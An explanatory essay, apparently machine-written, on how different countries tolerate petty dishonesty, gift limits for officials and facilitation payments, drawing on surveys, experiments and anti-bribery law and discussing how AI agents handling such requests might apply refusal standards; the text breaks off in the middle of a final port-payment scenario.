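# How Acceptable Corner-Cutting Differs Between Countries, and Which Standard AI Agents Should Apply

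## What corner-cutting is, and how its acceptance is measured across countries

In every country, many people excuse some small breaches of the rules, but which breaches they excuse differs between countries. Giving an official a gift, leaving a cash job off a tax return or faking a sick day can pass without comment in one country and get someone fired in another. These differences also affect AI agents, which are programs built on language models that send messages, fill in forms and make payments for a user, because one agent can serve people in many countries.

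Suppose that in the last week of the school year, three parents in different countries send the same agent an identically worded request to buy a voucher worth about a day's wage and send it to their daughter's teacher with a thank-you card. In the first country, public-service rules let teachers accept presents below a set value, and the voucher is below it. In the second, the law bars teachers from accepting anything, but most families in the class give something every summer and nobody remembers a complaint. In the third, no rule covers such a voucher, but the other families would see it as an attempt to buy marks. The agent cannot tell from the wording which situation it is in.

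Corner-cutting is minor rule-bending or untruth, for convenience or small gain, that some people in a society excuse. "Minor" excludes embezzlement and organised fraud. People in the society must also disagree about the act, since one that everyone condemns is plain wrongdoing there and one that nobody minds is ordinary conduct. Whether something counts as corner-cutting is therefore partly a question of fact that has to be measured. Most corner-cutting also affects a third party, a person or organisation that did not ask for the act, such as the employer who pays for the invented sick day or the other families in the teacher's class.

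### Law, common practice and approved practice

When people describe what is "acceptable" in another country, they tend to conflate three things that vary separately. The law is what statutes and regulations permit or forbid. Common practice is what people there actually do, whether or not they approve of it. Approved practice is what they say is acceptable, whether or not they do it.

People can believe corruption is widespread in their country and still disapprove of it. In spring 2025, the Greek research organisation diaNEOsis surveyed 1,200 people, who rated the amount of corruption in their country at 8.1 out of 10 on average, according to its *World Values Survey* (2026). The same people gave accepting a bribe a mean of 2.1 on a scale where 10 means "always justifiable". The 8.1 measures perceived corruption rather than the number of bribes, but it would still be a badly misleading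 guide to what Greeks approve of.

Common practice can also lead people to approve of corner-cutting. Rogelio Alicor Panao, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, says that Filipinos who denounce corruption in public life still rationalise it "as a practical necessity", according to The Star's *Survey* (2025). He points to red tape and underfunded offices, where a bribe is a way to get anything done at all. The OECD and three accountancy bodies regularly survey public trust in tax, according to the OECD's *Asia leads global confidence in tax fairness but trust gaps persist* (2025). AB magazine's *Tax accountants most trusted* reports that, in the 2025 survey, the share of respondents who said that cheating on tax is never acceptable fell from 61% to 54% in a year. The most common reason for excusing it was that taxes are too high, but respondents in South Asia were more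 likely to reason that "everyone does it".

People's opinion of their compatriots' morals is a poor measure of which behaviours they accept themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), which covers 25 countries, the United States is the only one where more adults rate their compatriots' morals as bad (53%) than as good (47%). Yet on most of the nine behaviours Pew asked about, Americans' own judgments fall in the middle. For example, 39% call homosexuality morally wrong, compared with 5% in Sweden and 96% in Nigeria.

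### What people say: the World Values Survey

Most figures on which practices people approve of come from the World Values Survey, an academic project that has asked people around the world the same questions since 1981, in waves of several years. The seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, is the latest that allows a full comparison. The eighth began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

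Interviewers read out a list of actions and ask whether each "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". People answer with a number from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The actions listed in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) include avoiding a fare on public transport, cheating on taxes, claiming government benefits without being entitled to them, and accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties. Researchers also use these answers to check what language models know about different countries. *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality* (2024) reports that a model's accuracy depends on the moral domain.

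King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) covers 24 countries and groups answers 1 to 3 as "not justifiable". The results vary widely, as five of those countries illustrate.

| Country (fieldwork) | Avoiding a fare | Cheating on taxes | Claiming benefits wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (2019) | 96% | 97% | 88% |
| Nigeria (2017–18) | 87% | 90% | 88% |
| Indonesia (2018) | 75% | 78% | 63% |
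| France (2018) | 73% | 85% | 54% |
| Philippines (2019) | 39% | 52% | 31% |

*Share of respondents who called each act not justifiable (answers 1 to 3 out of 10).*

Cheating on taxes lacks majority support in every country in the table and in the other 19. The countries differ in how many people chose a middle answer. In the Philippines, 26% of respondents called wrongful benefit claims justifiable outright, and another 43% chose a number from 4 to 7.

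Countries also can't be ranked in a single order from strict to lenient. The French and the Indonesians give nearly the same answers on fare-dodging, but the French are stricter about tax cheating and the Indonesians are stricter about wrongly claiming benefits. In China, 94% reject tax cheating but only 60% reject wrongly claiming benefits. Strictness does not follow wealth either, since Nigerians are stricter than Canadians on all three acts, by 28 points on fare-dodging. An AI agent that used a single leniency setting for each country would misjudge many requests.

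The available figures on bribes count only the people who chose 1, "never justifiable", a stricter measure than the one in the table. The Star reports 81.7% for Singapore, 81% for Japan, 70.4% for Indonesia, 69.9% for Thailand and 30.6% for the Philippines. In the Philippines, 7.9% chose 10, "always justifiable", the highest share in the region.

The size of the gap between countries depends heavily on which answers the analyst groups together. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in an online catalogue of survey data, shows that 61% of the Americans in the 2017 sample chose 1 for cheating on taxes, and 82% chose something from 1 to 3. For Morocco in 2021, the IHSN figures are 53% and 67%. The gap between the two countries is 8 points if the analyst counts only those who chose 1, and about twice that, nearly 16 points, if the analyst counts everyone who chose 1 to 3. These percentages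 come from raw counts of respondents, not weighted to match the population.

Survey answers about cheating seem fairly stable over time. King's College London found that 2% of Britons called fare-dodging justifiable in 1981 and that the share had barely changed by 2022, while acceptance of homosexuality rose from 12% to 66%. Acceptance of tax cheating fell from 7% to 1%. Figures from 2018 or 2019 may therefore be less out of date than they look, though Britain is only one country.

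### What people do when nobody can check

Experiments measure what people do, which may differ from what they say. The economists Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz published the best-known experiment on this subject in *Nature* in 2016. They recruited 2,568 students, with an average age of just under 22, in 23 countries, including Austria, Sweden, Tanzania and Vietnam.

Each student sat alone in a cubicle, rolled a six-sided die twice in an opaque cup, and reported only the first roll. The students knew that nobody else could see the die. They earned one unit of money for reporting a 1, two for a 2, and so on up to 5, but nothing for a 6. Gächter and Schulz set the unit in each country to match local purchasing power, so the temptation to misreport was about the same everywhere.

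Nobody can detect an individual lie in this design, but lying raises the average claim. If everyone is honest, each number turns up a sixth of the time and the average claim is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 0) / 6 = 2.5 units. If everyone claims the maximum, the average is 5. Gächter and Schulz also calculated an intermediate case, in which students report the better of their two rolls. This breaks the rule, but students can more easily go on feeling honest because they did roll the number. In this case, the chances of claiming 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in 36, and the average claim is 125/36, or about 3.47.

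To describe the society around the students, they built an index of the prevalence of rule violations. It combines three measures for 159 countries: Freedom House's rating of political rights, the size of the shadow economy (as a proxy for tax evasion) and the World Bank's corruption indicator. All the data are from 2003, when most participants were children, at least eight years before the experiments. The world average is 0, and higher values mean more violations. Among the 23 countries, Austria had the lowest value, −3.1, and Georgia the highest, 2.0.

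Students from the 14 countries with a below-average index claimed 3.17 units on average, compared with 3.53 for students from the nine countries above the average. The 0.36-unit difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, since complete honesty and complete dishonesty are 2.5 units apart. Each extra point on the index was associated with claims about 0.115 units higher, which predicts a gap of roughly 0.6 units between Austria and Georgia, at opposite ends of the range.

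Country averages ran from 2.96 to 3.96, so in every country students as a group were less than fully honest but claimed well below the maximum. In 13 of the 23 countries, the claims were statistically indistinguishable from those of students reporting the better roll. This isn't proof, with around 110 students per country, but it fits the idea that most cheating in the experiment involved bending a rule rather than inventing a number, and bending a rule is close to corner-cutting as defined above.

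The link with the index also depends on the kind of cheating. Gächter and Schulz estimated the share of students who claimed the maximum whatever they rolled, which ranged from 0.3% to 38.3% across countries and had no relation to the index. The share of fully honest students did vary with the index and was lower where rule violations were common. They estimated it as six times the share who reported the worthless 6, which gave an average of 48.9% and a range of 4.3% to 87%. The true range is surely narrower, because in a sample of 110, luck with the dice alone would typically shift the estimate by about 15 points.

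The students also rated how justifiable they found various acts of cheating. Those with stricter views claimed less money, even after Gächter and Schulz controlled for the index and for personal traits such as age and sex. The effect was modest, but it gives some evidence that answers to questions like those in the World Values Survey are related to behaviour.

In a later experiment, researchers handed in 17,003 "lost" wallets at businesses and institutions in 355 cities and 40 countries, and counted how many got back to their owners. Day (2026), in *These are the most dishonest countries in the world, according to science*, reports that Switzerland, Norway and the Netherlands had the highest return rates, and that the result depended on how much money was inside. The experiment tested whether staff at a counter would go to some trouble for a stranger, so it is weak evidence of how the same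 people fill in a tax return. It is also too narrow to support the title's claim about the "most dishonest countries".

### What the measures cannot show

Country averages hide differences between groups within a country. King's College London found that 56% of people aged 18 to 24 in the United Kingdom think fare-dodging is at least potentially justifiable, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. The figure for the Philippines as a whole is 61%, so young Britons as a group are closer to Filipinos than to older Britons on this question. Using data from 58 countries, *What determines the justifiability for accepting bribes and cheating on taxes?* finds that people with a university education tend to be less tolerant of bribe-taking, while people with higher incomes tend to be more tolerant of it. An AI agent can therefore infer rather little from a user's country alone about what that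 user, or the user's neighbours, would approve of.

Some national samples are also tiny. Moritz Schmid and Jürgen Willems, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, estimated how susceptible 18,000 public servants in 90 countries were to corruption from their answers to questions about bribes, taxes and benefits. A Bulgarian news report on the study, *Администрацията ни е по-трудна за подкупване от тази в Германия* ("Our administration is harder to bribe than Germany's"), said that 11.11% of Bulgarian officials were inclined to take bribes. Only 81 of the respondents were Bulgarian, so the figure represents nine people, and it is based on their attitudes rather than on any actual bribes.

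The die-roll experiment has the opposite weakness. Using students everywhere makes the countries easier to compare, but students are young, and judging by the British figures, young people are unusually tolerant of small-scale cheating. Few students have dealt with a customs officer or hired anyone for cash. We don't know how market traders or self-employed plumbers would have behaved.

Respondents' wish to look good can also distort their answers. In the Greek survey, 92% said that they always or usually vote, but official turnout in June 2023 was 53%. Errors in the voter rolls explain part of that gap, as diaNEOsis notes, but hardly all of it. People who overstate how often they vote may well understate how acceptable they find bribes. Interview methods also differ between countries. Most countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey relied on face-to-face interviews, according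 to its documentation, while Japan and Australia used online and postal questionnaires. If people admit more in a questionnaire than to an interviewer, this should make the Japanese look more lenient than they are, yet they still rank as the strictest of the five in the table. The difference in method therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between Japan and the Philippines, though it could explain smaller gaps.

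The questions also only loosely match the requests an AI agent receives. The bribery question is about the official who accepts the money, whereas a user of an AI agent would be the one paying, perhaps under pressure. The 16 acts in the Greek round do not include lying while haggling, false sick notes or favours through a cousin. Evidence on those has to come from national law and narrower studies.

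The direction of cause is the hardest thing to establish. Corrupt institutions may teach people to cheat, people who cheat may produce corrupt institutions, or something older may cause both. Gächter and Schulz used an index from 2003, so their students could not have shaped it. They could not rule out an older common cause, and they found a hint of one, since students' claims were also lower in countries whose rulers had faced stronger legal limits in the 1890s. They suggest that institutions and values evolved together, each reinforcing the other. The evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

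### Three refusal standards

An AI agent has to act without waiting for that question to be settled. Its refusal standard is its rule for deciding which requests to decline, and there are three main candidates. Under a single standard, the agent applies the same rule to every user in every country, so the three parents with their vouchers all get the same answer. Under a local-law standard, it declines only what the applicable law forbids, so it refuses only the parent whose country bars gifts to teachers. Under a user's-norms standard, it follows what is acceptable in the user's own culture, so it refuses the parent whose neighbours would see an attempt to buy marks. Whether this last standard also refuses the parent in the country where such gifts are illegal but usual depends on whether "acceptable" means common practice or approved practice.

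## When a gift becomes a bribe

The three parents' vouchers cost the same and arrive with the same card, so nothing in the present makes one of them a bribe. A bribe is something of value given to someone in a position of trust so that they will misuse that position. The giver and receiver gain, and a third party loses, such as the taxpayers or the other children in the class. A gift has no such purpose, but people seldom state their purposes, so laws and ethics codes rely on signs that an outsider can check.

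The most direct sign that a gift is a bribe is that the giver expects something in return. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), US federal employees may accept certain small gifts, but not in return for being influenced in an official act, so even a $15 mug can be a bribe. Most such bargains are unspoken, and in those cases timing is often the best evidence. A hamper that reaches a procurement officer a week before she awards a contract is harder to explain than one that goes to every client every December. Openness also matters, since a giver who records the gift in the company's accounts and hands it over in front of colleagues is probably not buying a secret favour. An expensive gift is more suspect, because few people would spend a month's wage just to be polite.

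Whether a gift is a bribe also depends on the receiver's job. A plumber can accept a bottle of whisky from any customer, but a building inspector should not accept one from a builder, because the inspector owes the public an impartial decision about that builder's work. Inspectors get presents from friends and relatives too, so the rules need a way to tell these from gifts given because of the job. Under the US rule, eCFR's *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*, this depends on the history of the relationship and on who actually pays. In one example, a contractor's employee offers two $30 concert tickets to a Peace Corps employee. The two follow each other on social media but have never met socially outside work, so the Peace Corps employee must decline.

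### Limits in five countries

Three of the five countries here set figures or outright bans for officials.

| Receiver | Present | Meal | Money for a wedding or funeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employee | $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source | Counts towards the same $20 and $50 | None |
| South Korean official | 50,000 won; for farm and fishery goods 150,000 won, or 300,000 won around traditional holidays | 50,000 won | 50,000 won |
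| Japanese national official | None | Simple food and drink at a work meeting | None |

*The most each may accept from a company that does business with their office. The US and Japanese rules make exceptions for genuine private relationships.*

The US limits, in force in August 2026, include detailed rules against getting round them. If four employees of one contractor each give an official a $10 present, the official has received $40 from a single source. If six contractors each put $20 towards a $120 clock, the official can't accept it, because it is one gift worth $120. An official also can't pay the difference to keep a present worth more than the limit. An official can accept a $15 gift card for a coffee chain, but not one issued by a credit card company, because it works like cash.

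The $20 cap dates from 1992. When the Office of Government Ethics revised the rules in 2016, it conceded that $20 bought less than it used to but saw no compelling argument for raising the cap, according to FEDweek. The Office of Government Ethics (2016) gave two reasons for restricting gifts, both from a 1960 study by New York City's bar association. Gifts may give the giver illicit influence, and "in any case they create a suspicious and unhealthy appearance". The second reason would justify a limit even if gifts never changed an official's decision.

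South Korea's Improper Solicitation and Graft Act covers journalists and private school staff as well as officials, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't ups limit on meal prices under anti-graft law to 50,000 won* (2024). The law generally treats gifts as bribes, with exceptions for official duties, social customs and rituals up to the limits in the table, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*, a guide in which law firms describe their own countries' rules. The higher limit applies to farm and fishery products, and to processed goods containing more than 50% of such products. It doubles around the traditional holidays, as Kim, Lee and colleagues note in the guide's South Korean chapter.

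That higher limit is due in large part to farm policy. A box of pears worth 150,000 won presumably sways an official about as much as a scarf at the same price, but only the pears are legal. Increases have been contentious. In 2021, with farmers struggling during the pandemic, the government refused to raise the holiday limit to 200,000 won because repeated exceptions could undermine the purpose of the law, Moon reported in *This Chuseok, "Public Officials Cannot Receive 200,000 Won Hanwoo Gifts" 'Final Word'*. By 2024 the holiday doubling was part of the law, and the government was raising the meal limit from 30,000 won, where it had stood since 2003, to 50,000 won, according to Asia Economy's *The Limit for Meal Expenses under the Improper Solicitation Act Raised*. Korea Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, opposed the change in *Raising the Meal Expense Limit to 50,000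 Won for Public Officials*, asking whether the government was setting the stage for condoning corruption.

In Japan, what an official may accept depends first on who is giving. The *National Public Service Ethics Code* (Japanese Law Translation, 2000) bars national officials from taking presents from, or playing golf with, an "interested party", such as a company that holds or seeks a contract, permit or subsidy that the official handles. They can keep souvenirs or advertising material that the company hands out widely. When an official changes jobs, the old post's interested parties generally still count as such for three years. An official who pays for their own dinner with an interested party must still notify an ethics supervisor if their share exceeds 10,000 yen. Officials may accept gifts from anyone else within the limits of social convention. According to UNAFEI, a United Nations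 crime-prevention institute in Tokyo, the code followed a series of scandals, and local governments, which it does not cover, have similar rules.

The UK's Bribery Act 2010 sets no monetary threshold for when a gift becomes a bribe. Under the Ministry of Justice's guidance on the act, reasonable and proportionate hospitality is an ordinary part of business, but the more lavish the entertainment, the more strongly it suggests that the host meant to buy influence. The disciplinary rules of China's Communist Party, to which most Chinese officials belong, prohibit accepting gifts that could affect the impartial performance of duties or that clearly go beyond normal reciprocity. Chinese regulators also issue guidance for particular industries. According to Chambers, the market regulator published guidelines on commercial bribery for healthcare companies in January 2025.

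An AI agent can check a gift's price against a 50,000-won limit, but to judge whether the gift is "normal reciprocity," it needs to know what people in that line of work usually give each other.

### Presents that people expect

South Korea's holiday limits exist because people there send presents at Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival, and at Lunar New Year. They give fruit and Korean beef to relatives, clients and other business contacts. In both South Korea and Japan, guests bring money to weddings and funerals, and a supplier who attends a client's family funeral would normally do the same. A South Korean official may accept up to 50,000 won in condolence money, but the Japanese code lists condolence money, farewell gifts and congratulatory gifts in its ban, so that nobody can argue that custom exempts them.

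Refusing such a present can easily offend. The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss argued in *The Gift* (1925) that people are obliged to give, accept and repay presents, and that refusing one rejects the relationship. A client who sends back a box of pears may also seem to accuse the sender of bribery. A published limit makes offence less likely, because the client can cite the law and stay on good terms with the sender. Employees can likewise cite the US rule, under which it is "never inappropriate and frequently prudent" to decline a gift that might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality.

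Lawmakers sometimes write a law to change a custom. The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which administers the South Korean act, describes improper solicitation and bribery in its handbook as "malicious customs of our society" (ACRC, 2017). An AI agent that looked only at the gifts South Korean companies used to send would have followed practices the act was meant to end.

### Whether a small gift sways the receiver

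Gift limits are based on the assumption that small presents are mostly harmless. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt tested this in a Munich laboratory with 740 undergraduates, according to the American Economic Association. Each decision maker chose between two products on behalf of a "client", played by another student. Before choosing, some decision makers received a small gift from one of the sellers. The gift came with no conditions, and the decision maker would have no later dealings with the seller in which to return the favour.

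Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, report that decision makers favoured the giver's product even though they understood why they had received the gift. The effect was stronger when the client bore the cost than in an ordinary exchange between two people, which is worrying because someone else nearly always bears the cost of an official's decisions. The 2012 working paper of the same title also reports that withholding the gift provoked a strong negative response. A supplier who sends nothing may therefore be at a disadvantage where everyone else sends a hamper.

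The study raises doubts about whether the limits in the table work. According to the working paper, disclosure and size limits do not reduce the effect of gifts, though in the published version the wording is only that they "may be ineffective". The participants were students in one city who risked neither a job nor prosecution, so Korean or American officials might respond differently. The experiment also didn't test whether limits protect appearances, the other purpose that the Office of Government Ethics named.

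### The 18-nation bribery game

Other experiments have studied outright bribes between people of different nationalities. Dorrough, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional bribery*, recruited 5,582 adults in 18 nations, matching each sample to the population by age and gender. Participants played online, first as a citizen who needs a licence to use natural resources. The citizen could make the official payment or offer a public official a cheaper "unofficial payment", which the official could accept or reject. This bribe buys a lower price, unlike payments that only speed up a routine act. If the official accepted, the citizen gained 15 "Taler" (€0.75) and the official gained 10 (€0.50), compared with the official payment. The researchers then cut a real donation to a climate charity, so the bribe harmed a third party.

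Each participant made this choice 18 times, once for an official from each nation including their own, and then made 18 more choices as the official. They also guessed how often people from each nation would offer or accept, and earned a bonus for accurate guesses. The supplement to *Bribery across nations* shows that the partner's nation predicted bribe offers about five times as well as the participant's own nation did, but neither predicted much (0.027 and 0.006 on a measure where 1 would be a perfect fit). Most of the variation came from differences between individuals or from factors the model left out.

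The University of Cologne's *Biases about bribery in certain countries facilitate corruption* found that, across 18 nations, people from the countries expected to be most bribable tended to accept fewer bribes than the others. Participants expected 42% of Americans and 47% of Russians to accept a bribe, but 56% of Americans and 33% of Russians did. Their guesses were off by about 11 percentage points on average for foreigners and by 4 or 5 for compatriots. They still acted on these expectations, offering bribes to Indian officials almost twice as often as to Canadian ones. An AI agent that has learned about countries from what people write about them could easily make the same mistake and suggest bribing someone who would be insulted by the offer.

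The players faced no punishment, and the stakes were under a euro. *Country Perceptions Shape Transnational Bribery and its Deterrence* (Siol, Dorrough and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first weakness in a new version with 4,081 participants in 20 countries. An accepted bribe now carried a risk of detection based on expert ratings of the official's country, and both players lost everything if caught. Even so, 83% of participants varied their offers with the partner's nationality, while 15% never offered a bribe and 1% offered one to everybody. People offered fewer bribes where they thought detection was more likely, although the rates they expected ranged only from 45% for India and South Africa to 53% for the United States and Japan.

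The name people give a payment may also matter. *Framing effects on bribery behaviour* compared a bribery game in neutral wording with the same game in the language of bribery, in China and Uganda. The wording made no difference to the Chinese participants, who completed about 4.6 bribes per session either way. In Uganda, the average fell from 4.46 with neutral wording to 3.42 with bribery wording, and the share of citizens who offered no bribe rose from 11% to 31%. Some people will make a payment under a neutral name that they would refuse to make as a bribe. An AI agent that writes "a small token of appreciation" on the card helps people make such payments.

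### A holiday present for a client in public service

Suppose a company that sells laboratory equipment tells its agent, "Choose a nice present for our client and send it before the holidays. Up to $90." The client buys equipment for a government research institute. The agent first has to find out which government. If it is South Korea's, $90 is 126,000 won at an assumed rate of 1,400 won to the dollar.

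If the client is a US federal employee, the agent can't send a gift worth more than $20, even if the sales team splits the cost. It also needs to ask what the company's staff have already given the client this year, because their gifts count together toward a $50 annual limit. If one of them gave her an $18 mug in March and another bought her a $15 lunch in June, $17 remains for the rest of the year. A $20 box of chocolates in December would exceed the limit, but the same box on 2 January would be allowed because the count starts again.

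If the client works for a South Korean ministry, a fruit box at 126,000 won is within the limit for farm goods, but a set of candles at the same price costs more than twice what she may accept. The limit for farm goods is higher around traditional holidays. In 2024 it was 300,000 won from 24 August to 22 September, around Chuseok. Christmas is not one of these holidays, so a 250,000 won box of beef that would be legal around Chuseok is illegal in December. The institute may have stricter rules, which the agent should look up.

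In either country, the agent should ask whether the client is about to decide anything that affects the company. If she is choosing between suppliers this month, even a gift under the limit can look like an attempt to influence her, and it is a poor fit for the South Korean exceptions for official duties and customs. The agent could suggest waiting until she has decided. If the user had written "so that she remembers us when the tender closes", the agent should decline to send even the $15 mug.

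The agent can look up the limits, dates and prices, but it has to ask the user about the mug, the lunch and the tender. If the user doesn't answer, the agent can send a card without a gift. A card would also be the right choice for a client in a Japanese ministry, who couldn't accept the chocolates or the fruit.

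## Small payments that speed up officials

A facilitation payment, or "grease money", is a small payment to an official to speed up a routine act that the payer is already entitled to. For example, an importer who has paid the duty on a container and has every document in order might pay a customs officer $50 to release it today instead of next week. A supplier who sends a hamper before a tender, by contrast, hopes to sway a decision that could go either way.

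A facilitation payment differs from an ordinary bribe because the payer is already entitled to the official's act. At customs, the state still collects its duty and no banned goods get through, so the main losers are the importers who didn't pay and now wait longer. Outsiders can't easily see whether the payer was entitled to the act, and an Australian Senate committee admitted in *The facilitation payment defence* that such payments can be hard to tell from bribes.

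Countries' written laws rarely, if ever, permit corrupt payments to their own officials, according to the US Justice Department's handbook for companies, *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*. Governments disagree more about what their companies may pay officials in other countries. Extraterritorial law, which binds a country's people or companies for acts done abroad, governs those payments.

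The OECD's 1997 anti-bribery convention, the main treaty on the subject, requires member countries to make bribing foreign officials a crime but leaves them free to exempt small facilitation payments, as the Australian Parliament (2019) explains. Since 2009 the OECD has recommended that governments encourage companies to prohibit or discourage these payments, though it still doesn't require a ban.

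### The American exception

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 makes it a crime for American companies and citizens, and for foreign companies listed in the United States, to bribe foreign officials to win or keep business. It has an exception for payments that speed up "routine governmental action". The U.S. Code defines this to include scheduling inspections, connecting power and water, and loading and unloading cargo, but not any decision on whether, or on what terms, to give a company business.

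The Justice Department's handbook illustrates the exception with an invented mining company that needs permits to build a road to a port. The company's local representative pays a clerk a small sum to file and stamp the applications promptly, because he has faced three-month delays without such a payment. The exception covers this payment because the clerk must file the applications once the company has paid the official fee. The representative then learns that the road would damage a protected wetland and that a detour would add $1 million and six months. He makes a "modest" cash payment to the director of the natural resources department, who issues the environmental permit anyway. That payment is a crime because the director had discretion and the company should not have received the permit.

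The size of a payment matters less than what it buys. An Oklahoma company broke the law when its Venezuelan subsidiary paid customs officials about $7,000 to let through equipment that didn't comply with local regulations and to avoid a full inspection. In Nigeria, three subsidiaries of an oil-services supplier authorised at least 378 payments to customs officials, averaging about $5,600, partly to reduce or escape duties. Calling such payments "facilitating" doesn't protect a company either. A Swiss drilling company recorded payments to its customs agent under that label although its own staff believed they were bribes, and US authorities charged it with bribery and accounting offences.

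The American exception does not depend on the law of the country where the official works, so a facilitation payment can be legal under US law and a crime in the country where the company pays it. A separate defence covers payments that the written law of the official's country allows. When Congress created this defence in 1988, it made clear that the absence of a written law would not be enough. A company can't defend a bribe by showing that everyone there pays and nobody goes to prison for it. In a case about Azerbaijan's state oil company, a businessman argued that Azerbaijani law frees people from criminal liability if they report their own bribes. The court rejected the defence because a bribe that goes unpunished is still illegal.

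### Australia's three conditions, and countries without an exception

Australia also lets its companies make facilitation payments abroad, but on tighter terms, which the law firm Ashurst sets out in *Greasing the Wheels or Slipping on the Slope?*. The payment must be of minor value, and its sole or dominant purpose must be to speed up or secure a minor, routine government action. The payer must record the value, the date, details identifying the official and particulars of the action as soon as practicable. As in the United States, decisions to award or continue business don't qualify as routine government actions.

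The Australian legislation gives no figure for "minor", and no Australian court has yet considered the defence. A company that misjudges what counts as minor faces a maximum fine of at least A$33 million, and an individual faces up to ten years in prison. The record that protects the company in Australia is also written evidence of an offence in a country that forbids the payment, and it identifies the official.

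The Australian government allows these payments but advises against them. In 2018 a Senate committee recommended abolishing the legal defence for them after a transition period, but later amendments left it in place. The Attorney-General's Department warns that the defence may not exist under foreign law.

According to Ashurst, the United Kingdom, Canada and Brazil make no exception for these payments, so a British company that pays a foreign clerk $50 to stamp a complete application has paid a bribe. An American company making the same payment can rely on an exception with no upper limit on the amount. An Australian company can rely on a defence, but it can lose that defence by failing to record the payment.

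### What changed in the United States in 2025

On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new FCPA investigations for 180 days, unless the attorney general made an exception, and to write new guidelines. He objected to enforcement against Americans for "routine business practices in other nations". Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued the *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025) on 9 June. Under them, prosecutors prioritize bribery that involves drug cartels, harms identifiable American companies, threatens national security or shows strong signs of corrupt intent, such as large sums or elaborate concealment. They must consider the exception for facilitation payments, and they "shall not focus" on routine business practices or on "low-dollar, generally accepted business courtesies".

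"Routine business practices" could cover much more than the statute's "routine governmental action", which includes acts such as stamping a form. Paying officials for contracts, for example, could be a routine practice for businesses in some industry or country. The guidelines define neither "routine" nor "low-dollar", and in a speech in December 2025 Blanche did not specify what would qualify, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Common practice abroad, which Congress refused to accept as a defence in 1988, now affects which cases prosecutors pursue.

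It still isn't a defence, because the guidelines did not change the statute, and a footnote in them bars anyone from using the document to claim rights against the government. Ashurst thinks the current administration may read the exception more broadly than its predecessors did, but a court would not have to adopt that reading.

Enforcement has fallen sharply. The law firm WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) lists seven Justice Department actions in 2025, two of them against companies, compared with 28 in 2024. During Trump's first term, the average was more than 40 a year. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices listed companies, brought none in 2025, its first year without one in 25 years. According to McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, the Justice Department's list, last updated in July 2026, showed one corporate action dated that year.

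The Justice Department's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case*, a press release from July 2026, describes bribes connected to trains of corn and other products that the Scoular Company of Omaha sent into Mexico between 2013 and 2019. Scoular's customs brokers paid Mexican officials about $2,000 per train and billed the company for "reinspection fees". Inspectors had found dirt and soil in shipments, so the payments got officials to let through goods they should have held up, rather than to speed up routine approval, though they sound much like grease money. Scoular authorised more than $400,000 in bribes, avoided over $6.5 million in fees and costs, and agreed to pay just over $10 million. Some of the money also reached people linked to a cartel, which Scoular did not know.

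Other recent cases are even less like a $50 payment. Balt, a French medical device company, paid a physician at a state hospital to get the hospital to buy its products, according to Mondaq. The company avoided prosecution in March 2026 after reporting itself, cooperating and giving up $1.2 million. In October 2026, a former executive of a security-printing company pleaded guilty over a scheme to pay more than $14 million to a senior Brazilian tax official, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026).

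None of these cases shows how prosecutors would treat a doubtful small payment. Prosecutors probably wouldn't pursue one now. But Scoular settled in 2026 over a scheme that ended in 2019, so a payment made this year could come to light under an administration with different priorities.

### Does paying keep business moving?

Mining companies and small firms that work in high-risk countries say that business stops without these payments. Supporters of the Australian defence add, in Ashurst's summary, that the payer gains no improper advantage because the official makes no discretionary choice, and that a ban would put Australian companies at a disadvantage. They have a point about blame, since an importer with complete papers is closer to a victim of small-scale extortion than to someone who bribes an official to win a contract. Many people who disapprove of corruption still pay out of necessity,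 as Panao said of Filipinos.

Critics reply that facilitation payments are small bribes that have become established practice, and that a company that allows them confuses its staff about which payments are acceptable. The payments also look worse once many people make them. Suppose an officer clears 40 containers a day in order of arrival. If one importer pays $50 to move to the front, everyone who was ahead of that importer waits a little longer. If the importers of all 40 containers pay, the order goes back to what it was, so nobody's goods leave sooner, and the officer collects $2,000 a day. The officer then has a reason to work slowly for anyone who hasn't paid.

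In *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?* (1999), the economists Daniel Kaufmann and Shang-Jin Wei used surveys of firms to test whether bribes speed up officials. Managers at firms that paid more in bribes spent more of their time dealing with officials. This doesn't prove that paying causes delay, since firms that depend heavily on officials may face more demands, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that paying reduces delay.

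The Attorney-General's Department says that research and the experience of major companies show net gains from refusing to pay. It concedes that refusing carries short-term risks, which are greater for small businesses without a large company's bargaining power. The companies that can bear those risks are also the ones most able to make officials give in. An importer who says that $50 is the quickest way to get a container released today may well be right, even if such payments are part of why the port is slow.

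### Fifty dollars at the port

Suppose a manager writes to her company's AI agent, "Customs wants $50 to release our spare parts. Please send it to the broker today." The broker, a local firm that handles customs paperwork, says the parts will otherwise sit in the port for ten days. Local law forbids such payments. The company could be American, Australian or British.

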